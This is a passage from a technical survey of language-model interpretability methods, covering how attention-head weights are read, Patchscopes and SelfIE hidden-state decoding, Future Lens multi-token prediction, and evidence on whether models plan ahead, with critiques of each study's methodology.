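The scores mostly agree with what the heads write when the model runs. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation is between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations. For the relation that maps a word to its last letter, the correlation falls from 0.67 to 0.36 once the head can attend to the whole prompt, which suggests that some heads do different things in different contexts. Agreement doesn't show that vocabulary tokens describe the heads well, because both sides of the comparison use the same unembedding matrix.

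Removing heads is a more independent test. When Elhelo and Geva removed the country-to-capital heads from Pythia 12B, accuracy on capitals fell from 97% to zero, while accuracy on control tasks stayed at about 90%. Removing the same number of random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95%. The effect was less specific for comparative adjectives such as "bigger", where accuracy fell from 91% to 20% but accuracy on control tasks also fell, from 92% to 63%. These tests removed up to 150 heads at a time, so they support the selection of heads as a group more than the label on any one head.

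For a more open-ended search, they took the 30 tokens that each head's matrix amplifies most and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern in their strongest pairings. It found one in 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One head, for example, maps "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern was present. The rate of heads with patterns was 60–96% in middle and upper layers but 20–60% in the early and last layers. The method assumes that a head receives something like raw token embeddings and writes in the final layer's coordinates. Heads in early layers fit the second assumption badly, so their low rate does not show that they do less.

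Some newer work splits W_VO into singular directions, each pairing a direction the head reads from with one it writes to. *Beyond Components* (2025) uses this split to assign separate roles to different directions within a single head, which suits heads that perform several operations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that relying on weights alone can mislead, because a model does not use every direction equally. A head may strongly amplify a direction that rarely occurs in real text, so the paper weights each direction by how much the model's activations vary along it.

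## How does patching a hidden state into another prompt produce a description?

A Patchscope patches a hidden state into a second prompt and has the model continue the text, so the result can be a sentence instead of a ranked list of tokens.

### The steps and the settings

Suppose a researcher wants to know what Vicuna 13B, an open chat model with 40 layers, represents at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" after layer 6. That name is the source prompt. For such cases, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a target prompt that lists three names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Country in the Middle East", and ends with a bare "x". The procedure has four steps:

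1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the state at "Wales" after layer 6.
2. Apply a mapping to the saved vector if the target run needs one. Here it does not.
3. Run the model on the target prompt up to layer 6.
4. Overwrite the state at "x" with the saved vector, run the remaining layers and generate text as usual.

The examples set up a pattern of names followed by descriptions, so the model generates a description of whatever now occupies the last position. In this case, it generated Diana's name, her dates and a description of her as the first wife of Prince Charles. The target prompt mentions neither Diana nor Wales, and the layers after the patch have no access to the source prompt. The information that identified her must therefore have come from the single patched vector, although the later layers could have supplied the details of her life.

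A Patchscope has five settings: the target prompt T, a position i\* in it, a mapping f, a target model M\* and a target layer ℓ\*. If h_(i,ℓ) is the source state and h̄ denotes the states of the target run, the patch sets

h̄_(i\*,ℓ\*) ← f(h_(i,ℓ)).

The methods in the table all use the same model for the source and the target.

| Method | Target prompt | Patched position | Mapping | Target layer |
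| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit lens | has no effect | any | none | last |
| Linear shortcut | has no effect | any | fitted matrix | last |
| Next-token reading | random tokens paired with themselves | last token | none | same as source |
| Attribute extraction | "The largest city in x" | x | none | every layer tried |
| Entity description | names with descriptions, then x | x | none | same as source |
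| Multi-hop repair | the question itself | word before the described entity | none | every layer tried |

In the first two rows, no attention remains after the patch, so the target prompt cannot influence the result. Setting f(h) = 0 and using the source prompt as the target gives the common experiment of deleting a state. Future Lens, the subject of the next section, also fits the scheme. The notation shows which combinations earlier work had left out, mainly new target prompts with target layers well before the last, though Ghandeharioun and colleagues do not count the notation itself as a contribution.

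### SelfIE

At about the same time, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) built a similar tool, *SelfIE*, around ordinary instructions. Their target prompt is a user message made up of five placeholders, followed by the beginning of a reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They overwrite all five placeholders with the hidden state. In LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, which has 80 layers, the patch always goes into layer 3, whatever layer the state came from. Chen and colleagues expect the residual stream to give all layers a shared representation. The logit lens relies on much the same assumption, but in *SelfIE* the 77 layers after the patch might compensate for a mismatch.

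Language models tend to keep writing once they have started, so some of the text may have little to do with the state. *SelfIE* therefore gives each generated token a relevancy score:

P(token | prompt, earlier tokens, state) − P(token | prompt, earlier tokens).

Suppose the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". If "Mount" has a probability of 0.60 with the patch and 0.01 without it, its score is 0.59. If "attraction" has a probability of 0.90 after "tourist" either way, its score is zero, and it probably just follows from the preceding text. The score can be too low for words that do come from the state. Once "Mount" is in the text, "Everest" is fairly likely even without the patch, so it may get a low score even though the state identifies the mountain exactly.

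Chen and colleagues tested the readings on 3,400 short descriptions of imaginary places from TextWorld, a generator of text-based games. They patched the state at the last mention of an object and asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement of the object's condition. It chose correctly in 60–80% of cases, more often for states from later layers, and did about as well as a linear classifier trained on 100 examples. Guessing would be right about half the time, so 60% is a modest result. Smaller versions of the model scored worse, largely because they often gave neither answer (27% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter model, 18% for 13 billion and 4% for 70 billion). Such errors come from the model that writes the description and don't necessarily mean that the state lacks the information.

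In a second test, Chen and colleagues used the readings to change the model. When prompted to value humans above aliens, the model did so in all 100 test scenarios. They then adjusted one layer's weights so that its output approached a state whose description was about equality. Afterwards, the model weighed humans and aliens equally in 96% of its answers, compared with 1% when the target was a randomly chosen state. This is decent evidence that the description matched something in the state that affects the model's behaviour.

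### Reading the next token

Ghandeharioun and colleagues first tried Patchscopes on the task that vocabulary lenses were made for, predicting the model's output early. Their target prompt repeats random tokens, as in "tok₁ → tok₁; tok₂ → tok₂", and ends with one more token, whose state they replace. They used 2,000 texts and four models: LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B.

From layer 10 upwards, this prompt had higher Precision@1 and lower surprisal than the logit lens and the "tuned lens" in all four models, with gains of up to 98% in layers 18–22. Below layer 10, it performed about as well as the logit lens and slightly worse than the "tuned lens". Because the "tuned lens" baseline was fitted by regression, the experiment does not show how the prompt compares with the real tuned lens.

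The Patchscope also does far more computation than a lens, since a patch at layer 18 of a 40-layer model leaves 22 real layers to run. In those layers, the attention heads attend to pairs of random tokens instead of the source text, yet the model often reaches its original prediction. So from the middle layers onward, a single position often holds most of the information the model uses to predict the next token. This agrees with Yom Din and colleagues' finding that replacing attention in the later layers does less damage than replacing the other components.

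The exact tokens in the prompt make little difference. Five other random token series gave similar results on LLaMA2, particularly in the upper layers. A prompt made of padding and a single token did worse overall, so the repetition pattern seems to help.

### Asking for an attribute

A different target prompt can elicit information other than the next token. To test whether the country's largest city could be read from the state at "States" in "United States", Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched that state into the "x" of "The largest city in x" and checked whether the next 20 tokens included "New York City". They took the source states from Wikipedia sentences, so the surrounding text was usually unrelated to the attribute being tested.

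The experiment compared patching with a probe, a classifier trained to predict an attribute from the hidden state. It covered 12 attributes and 1,453 examples on GPT-J, and included only facts that the model could state when given the subject's name. The table shows seven of the attributes, with accuracy averaged over source layers.

| Attribute | Trained probe | Patchscope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country a food comes from | 5.1% | 63.8% |
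| A company's CEO | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| A country's currency | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Outside colour of a fruit | 35.5% | 71.0% |
| Phase of a substance | 73.8% | 91.9% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| Category of an object | 65.6% | 54.8% |

The Patchscope was significantly better on six of the 12 attributes and significantly worse on one, the category of an object. Its advantage was most consistent for states from early layers.

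The largest differences are due more to the probe's limitations than to what the hidden states contain. A probe can only output answers that appeared in its training examples, and half of the attributes had fewer than 40 examples in total. Since most companies have different CEOs, a probe trained on some companies could hardly identify the CEO of another. Attributes with only a few possible answers, such as phases and sports, allow a fairer comparison, and the results for those are mixed. The Patchscope still has the advantage of not needing a fixed list of answers.

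### Repairing a two-step answer

A model may correctly name the company that created Visual Basic Script and the CEO of Microsoft, yet fail to complete "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". By the end of that prompt, the hidden state may well represent Microsoft, but too late for the model to retrieve the CEO's name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues replaced the hidden state at "of", just before the description of the company, with the state from the last token. They also blocked attention between the two parts of the prompt. The model then continued as if the prompt were something like "The current CEO of Microsoft".

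Vicuna 13B answered both steps correctly on their own for 46 of 1,104 generated two-step questions, and the test used only those 46. In 33 of them, the first step goes from a food to its country. The model answered 19.57% correctly without help, 35.71% when the prompt included "Let's think step by step", and 50% with patching. The 35.71% figure does not match a whole number of questions out of 46. It would fit 15 of 42, so the number of questions may have differed.

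The comparison favours patching in two ways. The step-by-step baseline had only 20 tokens for both its reasoning and its answer, and the patch relied on knowing where each question divides into two parts. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this reliance and present the experiment as a proof of concept, not as a competitor to written reasoning.

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, a 2026 paper on reasoning, uses a related method. It takes states from a run in which the model writes out its reasoning and patches them, at the same layer, into the last position of a prompt that asks for a direct answer. In a control on LLaMA 3.1 8B, success fell from 100% to 20.7% as noise replaced more of the patched state's direction. The content of the patch clearly matters, but about a fifth of these answers were apparently correct without it.

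### Many attempts, one success

The attribute and multi-hop experiments share a generous counting rule. For attributes, a source state counts as correct if patching it into any target layer produces the answer. GPT-J has 28 layers, so each state gets up to 28 attempts of 20 tokens each, while the probe gets one answer. If an irrelevant patch had a 2% chance of producing the right word, and the attempts were independent, at least one of the 28 would succeed in

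1 − 0.98²⁸ ≈ 43%

of cases.

The multi-hop experiment counts a question as solved if any combination of source and target layers gives the right answer, which allows 40 × 40 = 1,600 attempts per question. If the attempts were independent, an accidental success rate of 0.05% per attempt would "solve" 55% of the questions. The real inflation must be much smaller, because patches at neighbouring layers tend to produce similar text. But the unaided model and the step-by-step prompt got only one attempt per question, so nobody can tell how much of the rise from 19.57% to 50% comes from this scoring rule.

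Most successful multi-hop patches went into target layers 6 to 16, which makes sense if the model has to receive "Microsoft" before it processes the request for a CEO. This is some evidence that the successes aren't all due to chance, since accidental ones would be less likely to cluster there. A stricter test would choose the layers using one set of questions, then make a single attempt at each question in another set. Patching in states from unrelated questions and counting successes by the same rule would also show how much chance contributes. A later section covers a different control, a model that receives no hidden state.

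### How a name becomes an entity

The entity-description prompt avoids this problem because each state is patched into the layer it came from, giving one description per layer. Vicuna 13B generated the descriptions below for "Diana, Princess of Wales" (those for layers 4 and 6 are shortened).

| Layer | Description |
| --- | --- |
| 1–2 | Country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | Country in Europe |
| 4 | Title held by queens |
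| 5 | Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales (and later King) |
| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales, the first wife of Prince Charles |

The patched state always comes from the word "Wales". In early layers it produces a description of that word alone, and in later layers the description draws on progressively earlier words. In Pythia 12B, the state at the last word of "Alexander the Great" produces a description of Great Britain at layer 1, the Wall Street crash of 1929 at layer 2 and the ancient ruler at layer 5. A classifier could identify the Wall Street crash only if someone had thought to include it as a label beforehand.

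The exact layer at which an entity appears is less certain than the table suggests. A state that represented only "Princess of Wales" might already lead the model to write about Diana, the best-known holder of the title. "Paris Hilton" is a better example because "Hilton" alone suggests hotels. Vicuna describes hotels from layer 2 to layer 4 and the television personality at layers 5 and 6.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 very popular and 200 obscure entities and compared the descriptions with Wikipedia's. They used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. In the Vicuna models, similarity rose over the first five layers and then slowly declined. Obscure entities scored much lower throughout, as expected if the models store little information about them.

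### The placeholder and the choice of target layer

The decline after layer 5 may come from the patching method rather than from the model losing track of the entity. From layer 7 onward, Vicuna's descriptions of "Paris Hilton" turn into remarks such as "Placeholder for a variable or concept" and "x is a placeholder". Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. A patch at layer 7 replaces the state at "x" only from that layer on, so the states at layers 1 to 6 still represent the letter. Each later token the model generates also passes through these lower layers, where its attention heads attend to the original "x". The first generated token avoids this contamination if "x" is the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts it directly from the patched position.

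Patching into an early layer removes more of the placeholder's influence and leaves more layers to interpret the state, but the state's coordinates may not match those the early layer uses. Patching a late state into the same layer it came from keeps more of the placeholder's influence. If results then decline with depth, the cause is hard to identify because the source and target layers increase together.

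The attribute experiment varied the source and target layers separately. Success was highest when both were in the first half of the model. It fell for late source layers, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute this to states shifting towards the next-token prediction. It also fell for late target layers, where more of the placeholder remains. In *SelfIE*, insertion below layer 20 generally worked best. Chen and colleagues suggest that after a later insertion, the information may not have enough layers left to reach the position that produces the output.

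The choice of placeholder may matter less than the position of the patch. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) patches vectors that summarise a prompt and compares several placeholder tokens. Results were similar for any neutral token that the tokenizer treats consistently, but worse when the patch was further from the placeholder. The paper does not prompt the model for descriptions, so these results may not apply to a prompt in which the model starts explaining what "x" is.

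### A larger model as the reader

The target model can differ from the one under study. Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched states from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B, and did the same with two sizes of Pythia. Because the models in each pair use different coordinates, they fitted an affine map from layers of the small model to layers of the large one. For next-token prediction, Precision@1 reached about 0.7 for Vicuna and 0.8 for Pythia. Early layers of the larger model were the best targets, and layers at similar depths tended to match.

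The larger Vicuna model generally described entities from the smaller model's hidden states more accurately than the smaller model did, for both popular and obscure names. Using the larger Pythia model helped little, because the 6.9-billion-parameter model was already better at the task than the 12-billion-parameter one.

Once the larger model has a rough idea of which entity the state represents, it may produce a better description because it has more information about that entity, rather than because it reads the state better. The affine map could also introduce errors because, like any regression, it can rely on correlation alone. All of these experiments stay within one model family, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues left patching between different families for future work.

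### Patchscopes as a detector

Later work has often used the method to find when a piece of information becomes available. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) uses almost the same entity-description prompt on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to detect when a model has identified an entity. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) instead prompts Llama-2-13B to choose which of two entities a patched mention refers to. A forced choice is easier to score than free text and leaves less room for invention, but the researcher has to supply the candidates. The method takes little compute. When *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) used a Patchscope to select layers in two 32-layer models, 500 examples took under 30 minutes on one GPU.

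In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions that require up to four steps and recorded the first layer at which a Patchscope produced each intermediate entity and the final answer. If the model worked through the steps in order, earlier entities should appear in earlier layers. For two-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the intermediate entity first appeared at layer 4.6 on average, at the subject's last token, and the answer at layer 10.1, at the end of the question. For four-step questions the order reversed, with the final answer appearing at layer 4.2 and the first intermediate entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues conclude that models recall many related facts at once in shallow layers and select among them later.

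Recording the first layer at which a word appears is another version of the any-layer rule, since a single accidental match in a shallow layer determines the result. Liu and colleagues warn that text generated from shallow layers is noisy and can contain the right entity by chance. They also combine three runs for each question. They therefore repeated the analysis after filtering out suspicious outputs, and the reversal for Llama 3's four-step questions remained. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but the finding still depends on how well the filters work.

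### Stronger signals and trained mappings

Patchscopes work much better on whole hidden states than on the output of a single component. Jacobi and Niv (2025) report in *Superscopes* that patching in an MLP's output almost never gives a meaningful description, so they multiply the vector by a number α before patching it. In one example with the name of a Princess of Wales, the MLP output at "Wales" gave "Tesla, Car Company" before amplification and "Royalty Title of a Woman" after.

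Jacobi and Niv argue that the features in an MLP output are too weak for the model to recognise. A likely reason is that layers normalise their input. Suppose the patched vector is (1, 0) and the next layer adds (0, 4). The sum, (1, 4), points mostly in the direction of the addition. Multiplying the patch by 8 gives (8, 0). The layer still adds about (0, 4), because normalisation removes the length of the input. The sum is then (8, 4), which points mostly in the patch's direction.

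If α is too large, it distorts the vector and the text gets worse. The *Superscopes* software tries several values of α and selects one using cosine similarity. Each additional value is another chance to get a plausible description by accident, so the method needs the same kind of control as the any-layer rule.

The mapping f, which most Patchscopes leave out, can also be trained. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) trains small adapters on vectors that already have labels. It replaces the placeholder's embedding with the adapter's output before the first layer, so no trace of the placeholder remains. The adapter can learn to convert the state into a form the early layers can process. But a trained component can also learn which descriptions are common, and this problem grows with the amount of training.

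### Assembling words from pieces

Early layers also have to combine the pieces of words that the tokenizer splits. Llama 2 receives "unhappiness" as "un", "h" and "appiness", so a lens limited to single tokens cannot show whether the model has combined them. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) patched the state at the last piece into the input of the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)".

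With states from layers 5 to 7 of Llama2-7B, the model reproduced the whole word in 64% of cases. The figure rises to 77.4% if a word counts as a success when the model reproduces it from any source layer.

Repeating a word exactly is a stricter test than describing an entity, because a plausible sentence isn't enough. The success rate rises steeply only around layers 3 and 4, which suggests that the model isn't just guessing "unhappiness" from "appiness", since guessing should also work with states from the very first layers. The rate falls again after layer 7. The placeholder cannot cause this drop, because the patch replaces it at the input. More likely, later states move away from the coordinates of input embeddings or begin to encode predictions of the next word.

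Kaplan and colleagues also split single-token words into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the last piece's hidden state was closer to the whole word's input embedding than to any other. This comparison needs no text generation. The match rate peaked above 80% around layer 15, and reached about 40% for misspelled words. The peak comes later than in the repetition test, but the two tests used different words, so the difference may not be due to the method.

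These readings show when a word becomes available, but not which parts of the model assemble it. To find those parts, Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, patched individual components between pairs of split words. When Llama2-7B reads "po" + "or", the state at "or" ends up close to the state for "poor" as a single token. The model handles "err" + "or" badly. Both words end in the same piece, so the difference between their states at "or" can only come from attention. Patching the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) from "poor" into "error" moved the final state towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between the failed and the successful word.

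In pairs that share the first piece instead, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", patching the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. So attention brings information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there. For ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", the attention patch had about an eighth of the effect it had on split words. The mechanism therefore seems fairly specific to assembling words.

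The two studies disagree about what the MLP does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as looking up a stored word in an internal dictionary. In their tests, MLP outputs pointed to the whole word in 85% of cases, before the hidden state did. Busigin and Pinter scaled the MLP's output gradually from zero to its normal size and found that the final state improved smoothly, which they take as evidence against a lookup. This experiment cannot settle the question, because adding half of a retrieved vector should also move the state part of the way.

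Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families. Models that encode word order by rotating vectors inside attention took 1 to 5 layers to assemble a word, while models that learn a separate vector for each position took 5 to 10. Their method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, so it cannot explain why more than a fifth of the multi-token words in *From Tokens to Words* never became readable.

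## How many future tokens can be read from one hidden state?

The word-assembly tests recovered tokens that were already in the input. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a hidden state also indicates future tokens beyond the next one.

Pal and colleagues studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,400 tokens. The model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The state at "in" has to support the prediction of "New", so the question is whether it also yields "York" and "City". Pal and colleagues count distances from zero, so N = 0 is "New", N = 1 is "York" and N = 2 is "City". They tested up to N = 3.

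### Four decoders

Two of the decoders are linear maps, trained separately for each layer and distance. The first multiplies the state by a matrix that scores every vocabulary token, without using the model's own unembedding matrix. For N = 1, it should rank "York" first. The second is a linear shortcut whose target lies at a later position. It predicts the final-layer state at the position of "New", from which the model would predict "York", and then applies the model's usual output step.

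The other two decoders are Patchscopes, and they patch the state into the same layer it came from. The fixed-prompt decoder overwrites the last position of one of four generic phrases, such as "The multi-tokens present here are". The learned-prompt decoder replaces the phrase with ten trained vectors, using a different set for each layer. The vectors are trained, with GPT-J unchanged, to minimise the KL divergence between the patched run's predictions and the original ones.

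The learned prompt's ten vectors contain 40,960 numbers, while a matrix from states to the vocabulary has about 206 million. The prompt therefore has much less room to memorise which words tend to follow which, but it can use all the model layers after the patch.

### Results on GPT-J

Pal and colleagues trained the linear maps on 100,000 token positions from the Pile, the collection of texts that GPT-J was trained on. They trained the learned prompts on 10,000 of these positions and tested on 1,000 others. For both training and testing, they kept only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Such positions are more predictable than average, and GPT-J may have memorised some of the passages, so accuracy on new text would probably be lower.

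At N = 1, the learned prompt's top token matches the model's own most often at layer 14, more than 48% of the time. For the next token itself, accuracy is highest at the last layer. The table shows Precision@1 at layer 14 for N = 1, grouped by the length of the token whose state is read. The last row is an average weighted by group size.

| Token being read | Share of test set | Map to vocabulary | Map to future state | Fixed prompt | Learned prompt |
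| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 4 characters | 57.8% | 26.5% | 24.9% | 21.8% | 46.9% |
| 4 characters or more | 42.2% | 23.9% | 24.4% | 18.0% | 52.1% |
| All | 100% | 25.4% | 24.7% | 20.2% | 49.1% |

For comparison, a bigram model, which guesses a token from a single earlier token using counts from 900,000 documents, gets 20.1%.

Accuracy rises sharply with the model's confidence. At N = 1, the learned prompt is right 26% of the time when confidence is below 30%, 57% and 77% of the time in the intermediate confidence ranges, and 95% of the time when confidence is above 90%. Long names do not explain the results, since accuracy on named entities is 44%, 42% and 37% at N = 1, 2 and 3, similar to or slightly lower than accuracy elsewhere.

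Pal and colleagues also built a tool that displays four expected tokens for every layer and position. For "Marty McFly from", the state at "from" gives "Back to the Future" at layer 25. Films first appear around layer 6, but several early readings begin with a country followed by "movie", so the four tokens do not always form a sensible phrase.

### The patched runs also receive the tokens in between

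According to the formulas, the patched runs receive more input than the linear maps, which matters when comparing the two. To predict the token at distance N, a patched run receives the prompt with the patched state, followed by the real tokens up to that point, while the linear maps receive only the state.

| Distance | Correct token | Input to the linear maps | Input to the patched runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
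| N = 0 | New | state at "in" | prompt with the state |
| N = 1 | York | state at "in" | prompt with the state, then "New" |
| N = 2 | City | state at "in" | prompt with the state, then "New York" |

A language model that has just read "New" might well predict "York" without any information about Madison Square Garden. The gap between 49% and 25% therefore reflects both a more powerful method of reading the hidden state and the extra information in the real tokens. The patched run also receives more of these tokens as N grows, with three at N = 3, so the slow decline in accuracy does not show that the state represents the fourth token almost as clearly as the second.

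The extra tokens cannot fully explain the accuracy, because the fixed prompt receives them too and does no better than the bigram model. They are also the same whichever layer the state comes from, so the rise in accuracy towards layer 14 probably reflects the state. The fall after layer 14 is harder to interpret because, as with other Patchscopes, a later patch leaves fewer layers to carry the information to the position where the prediction is made, here "New". Accuracy would therefore drop in the last layers even if the states there still contained "York".

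A direct control would be to run the learned prompt with "New" and a state from an unrelated text. The bigram model is a poor substitute for this control, and Pal and colleagues do not specify which token it predicts from. If it predicts "York" from "New", it has the same extra information as the patched runs but is a far weaker model than GPT-J. If it predicts from "in", it is a fair baseline for the linear maps, which beat it by only about five percentage points. In that case, decoders that receive only a single state provide fairly modest evidence that future tokens can be read from it.

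A successful reading does not necessarily mean that the state holds three separate tokens. The state could represent New York City as one place, and the remaining layers could then produce the tokens of its name.

### Preparation or by-product?

To predict "New" after "in", a model probably has to identify the city, and the same information also predicts "York". Reading "York" from the hidden state at "in" therefore doesn't show that the model prepared the word in advance. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this the breadcrumbs hypothesis: features computed for the present prediction also happen to be useful later. Their alternative is pre-caching, in which the model computes features for later positions even though they don't help the present prediction.

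Ordinary training can produce both. When a model gets a later token wrong, the correction also changes the computation at earlier positions, because attention connects them. Wu and colleagues block this route in what they call myopic training, so each position learns only to predict its own next token, although later positions can still read its hidden states. If a normally trained model does much better than a myopic one, pre-caching must be useful.

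The first test was an artificial task in which the model sometimes had to add up a function of each of the ten previous inputs. The task is easy if the model computes the function in advance at each position. A normally trained two-layer transformer learned to do this and had an error below 0.1. The myopic version had an error of about 1, not much better than the 1.26 it would get by always answering zero.

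The result was different for language. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 both ways and measured cross-entropy, the average surprisal of the correct next token.

| GPT-2 version | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- |
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions improves the normal model by 2.05, and the myopic model keeps about 94% of that gain, losing only 0.12. At this size, by-products seem to account for most of what later positions use. In experiments with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching was more important in larger models.

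In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, 3.29 for myopic training against 2.53 for normal training. Their method, as they describe it, also stops later errors from updating the matrices that prepare earlier states for attention, whereas Wu and colleagues allowed those updates. This stricter block may explain part of why their gap is larger.

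Rofin and colleagues also tested whether pre-caching is what makes future tokens readable. In Gemma 2 2B, they removed features one at a time and compared each removal's effect on the next prediction with its effect on all later ones. They then trained linear maps, similar to those in *Future Lens*, to predict tokens up to five positions ahead. At every distance, the maps relied less on the features that mainly affect later predictions. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

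The result suggests that *Future Lens* readings come largely from features that help predict the next token, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model prepares for later text. Many of the features with the most extreme ratios concern code and formal structure. For example, a feature that records an open bracket could affect everything up to the closing one without indicating which token comes exactly five positions later, so it would do little to help a linear map predict that token.

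### Does the future word change the words before it?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that decoding a future token is not enough to show planning. Future tokens are easy to decode from a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though it doesn't need to plan. They require an internal representation of a future word to cause the model both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to produce earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of "Austin" at "Texas" may meet the first condition but probably not the second, because the model would produce "is" anyway.

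*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar test, which requires that suppressing a feature linked to the future token changes the words in between. However, it links features to tokens by projecting the features through the unembedding matrix, so it could miss plans that the model stores in other coordinates.

The choice between "a" and "an" is a simple case because it depends on the word that follows. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it. Its features for "accountant" were active before it produced the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed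 made "an" much more likely. The effects were much weaker when the other features could not change in response, so the "accountant" features raise the score of "an" at least partly through other features.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, applied the linear map from *Future Lens* to the same choice between "a" and "an" in three newer models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They first found a direction in the token embeddings that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from the rest. Although it was trained only on words with regular spelling, it correctly classified nearly all exceptions such as "hour" and "university" (39 of 41 in the weakest case). They then invented 500 tokens, placed them in Chinese sentences and asked for English translations. Moving an invented token's embedding along this direction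 shifted the model's preference from "a" to "an".

Kim and Lee apply the *Future Lens* map and its reverse at the position where the model chooses the article, and conclude that the model predicts the coming noun and picks the article to match its sound. Here the readable future token affects an earlier word. The small models' success is consistent with the Qwen-3 results, because the Chinese sentence supplies the noun and the model doesn't have to work it out. In both studies, however, the models plan only a word or two ahead.

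### Planning a rhyme

Rhymes require planning over a longer distance. When Claude 3.5 Haiku read "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" at the end of the first line, and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, as they did in the swap of "fight" for "light" in Sonnet 4.5.

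Open models give weaker results. Hanna and Ameisen altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line in Qwen-3. In the larger models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did. By their definition, this is forward planning without backward planning.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a more positive conclusion from 23 open models. They add a vector for a different rhyme to one state near the end of the first line. They test backward planning by deleting the first line and the final word of the second, then having the model fill in that word again. They find that every model, without any added vector, chooses a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, and they conclude that models with as few as 1 billion parameters plan. But topic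 could produce some of this effect, because a first line that ends in "night" makes a second line about light more likely, even if the model ignores the rhyme until the last word.

The position of the edit also matters. Changing the state at the last word of the first line is close to changing the word itself, so the second line would rhyme with the new word even if the model had not planned ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) therefore compared this position with the line break after it. They patched in states from a run with a different last word, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the second line rhymed with the new word.

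| Model | States patched at the last word | States patched at the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

A linear probe can read the coming rhyme word at the line break in all three models, but only Gemma uses the information stored there. In Gemma, the information moves from the last word before the break to the break itself around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. The other two models take it directly from the last word when they generate the rhyme. This is the clearest warning in the literature for decoders like *Future Lens*, because it shows that a future word can be easy to read from a state that has almost no influence on whether the model produces it.

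### How far ahead, in newer models

On ordinary text, linear probes can predict only a few tokens ahead. Ma and Rui trained them on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 to predict the tokens each model would generate next. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing from word frequency. Probes identified the rhyme word far more often than ordinary tokens at that distance, though it also came about eight tokens after the line break. The probes for ordinary text had to learn scores for over 100,000 possible tokens from only 1,000 passages, so a better decoder might predict somewhat further ahead.

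How far ahead a hidden state can be read also depends on the model's task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on text from an artificial grammar held information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths held considerable information about tokens further ahead. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) studies the same question for events in a story, where the exact words may be unpredictable even when the next event is predictable.

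Much of the recent work on predicting several tokens aims to make models faster. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) observes that ordinary language models contain a lot of information about later tokens, and trains them with placeholder tokens to bring it out. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) also uses placeholders, but without training, and cites *Future Lens* as a reason to expect this to work. A placeholder at the end of a text can normally attend to everything before it, so these methods measure how much a model can predict about later tokens from the whole text, which may be far more than it could predict from any one hidden state.

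## What changes when a model is trained to describe hidden states?

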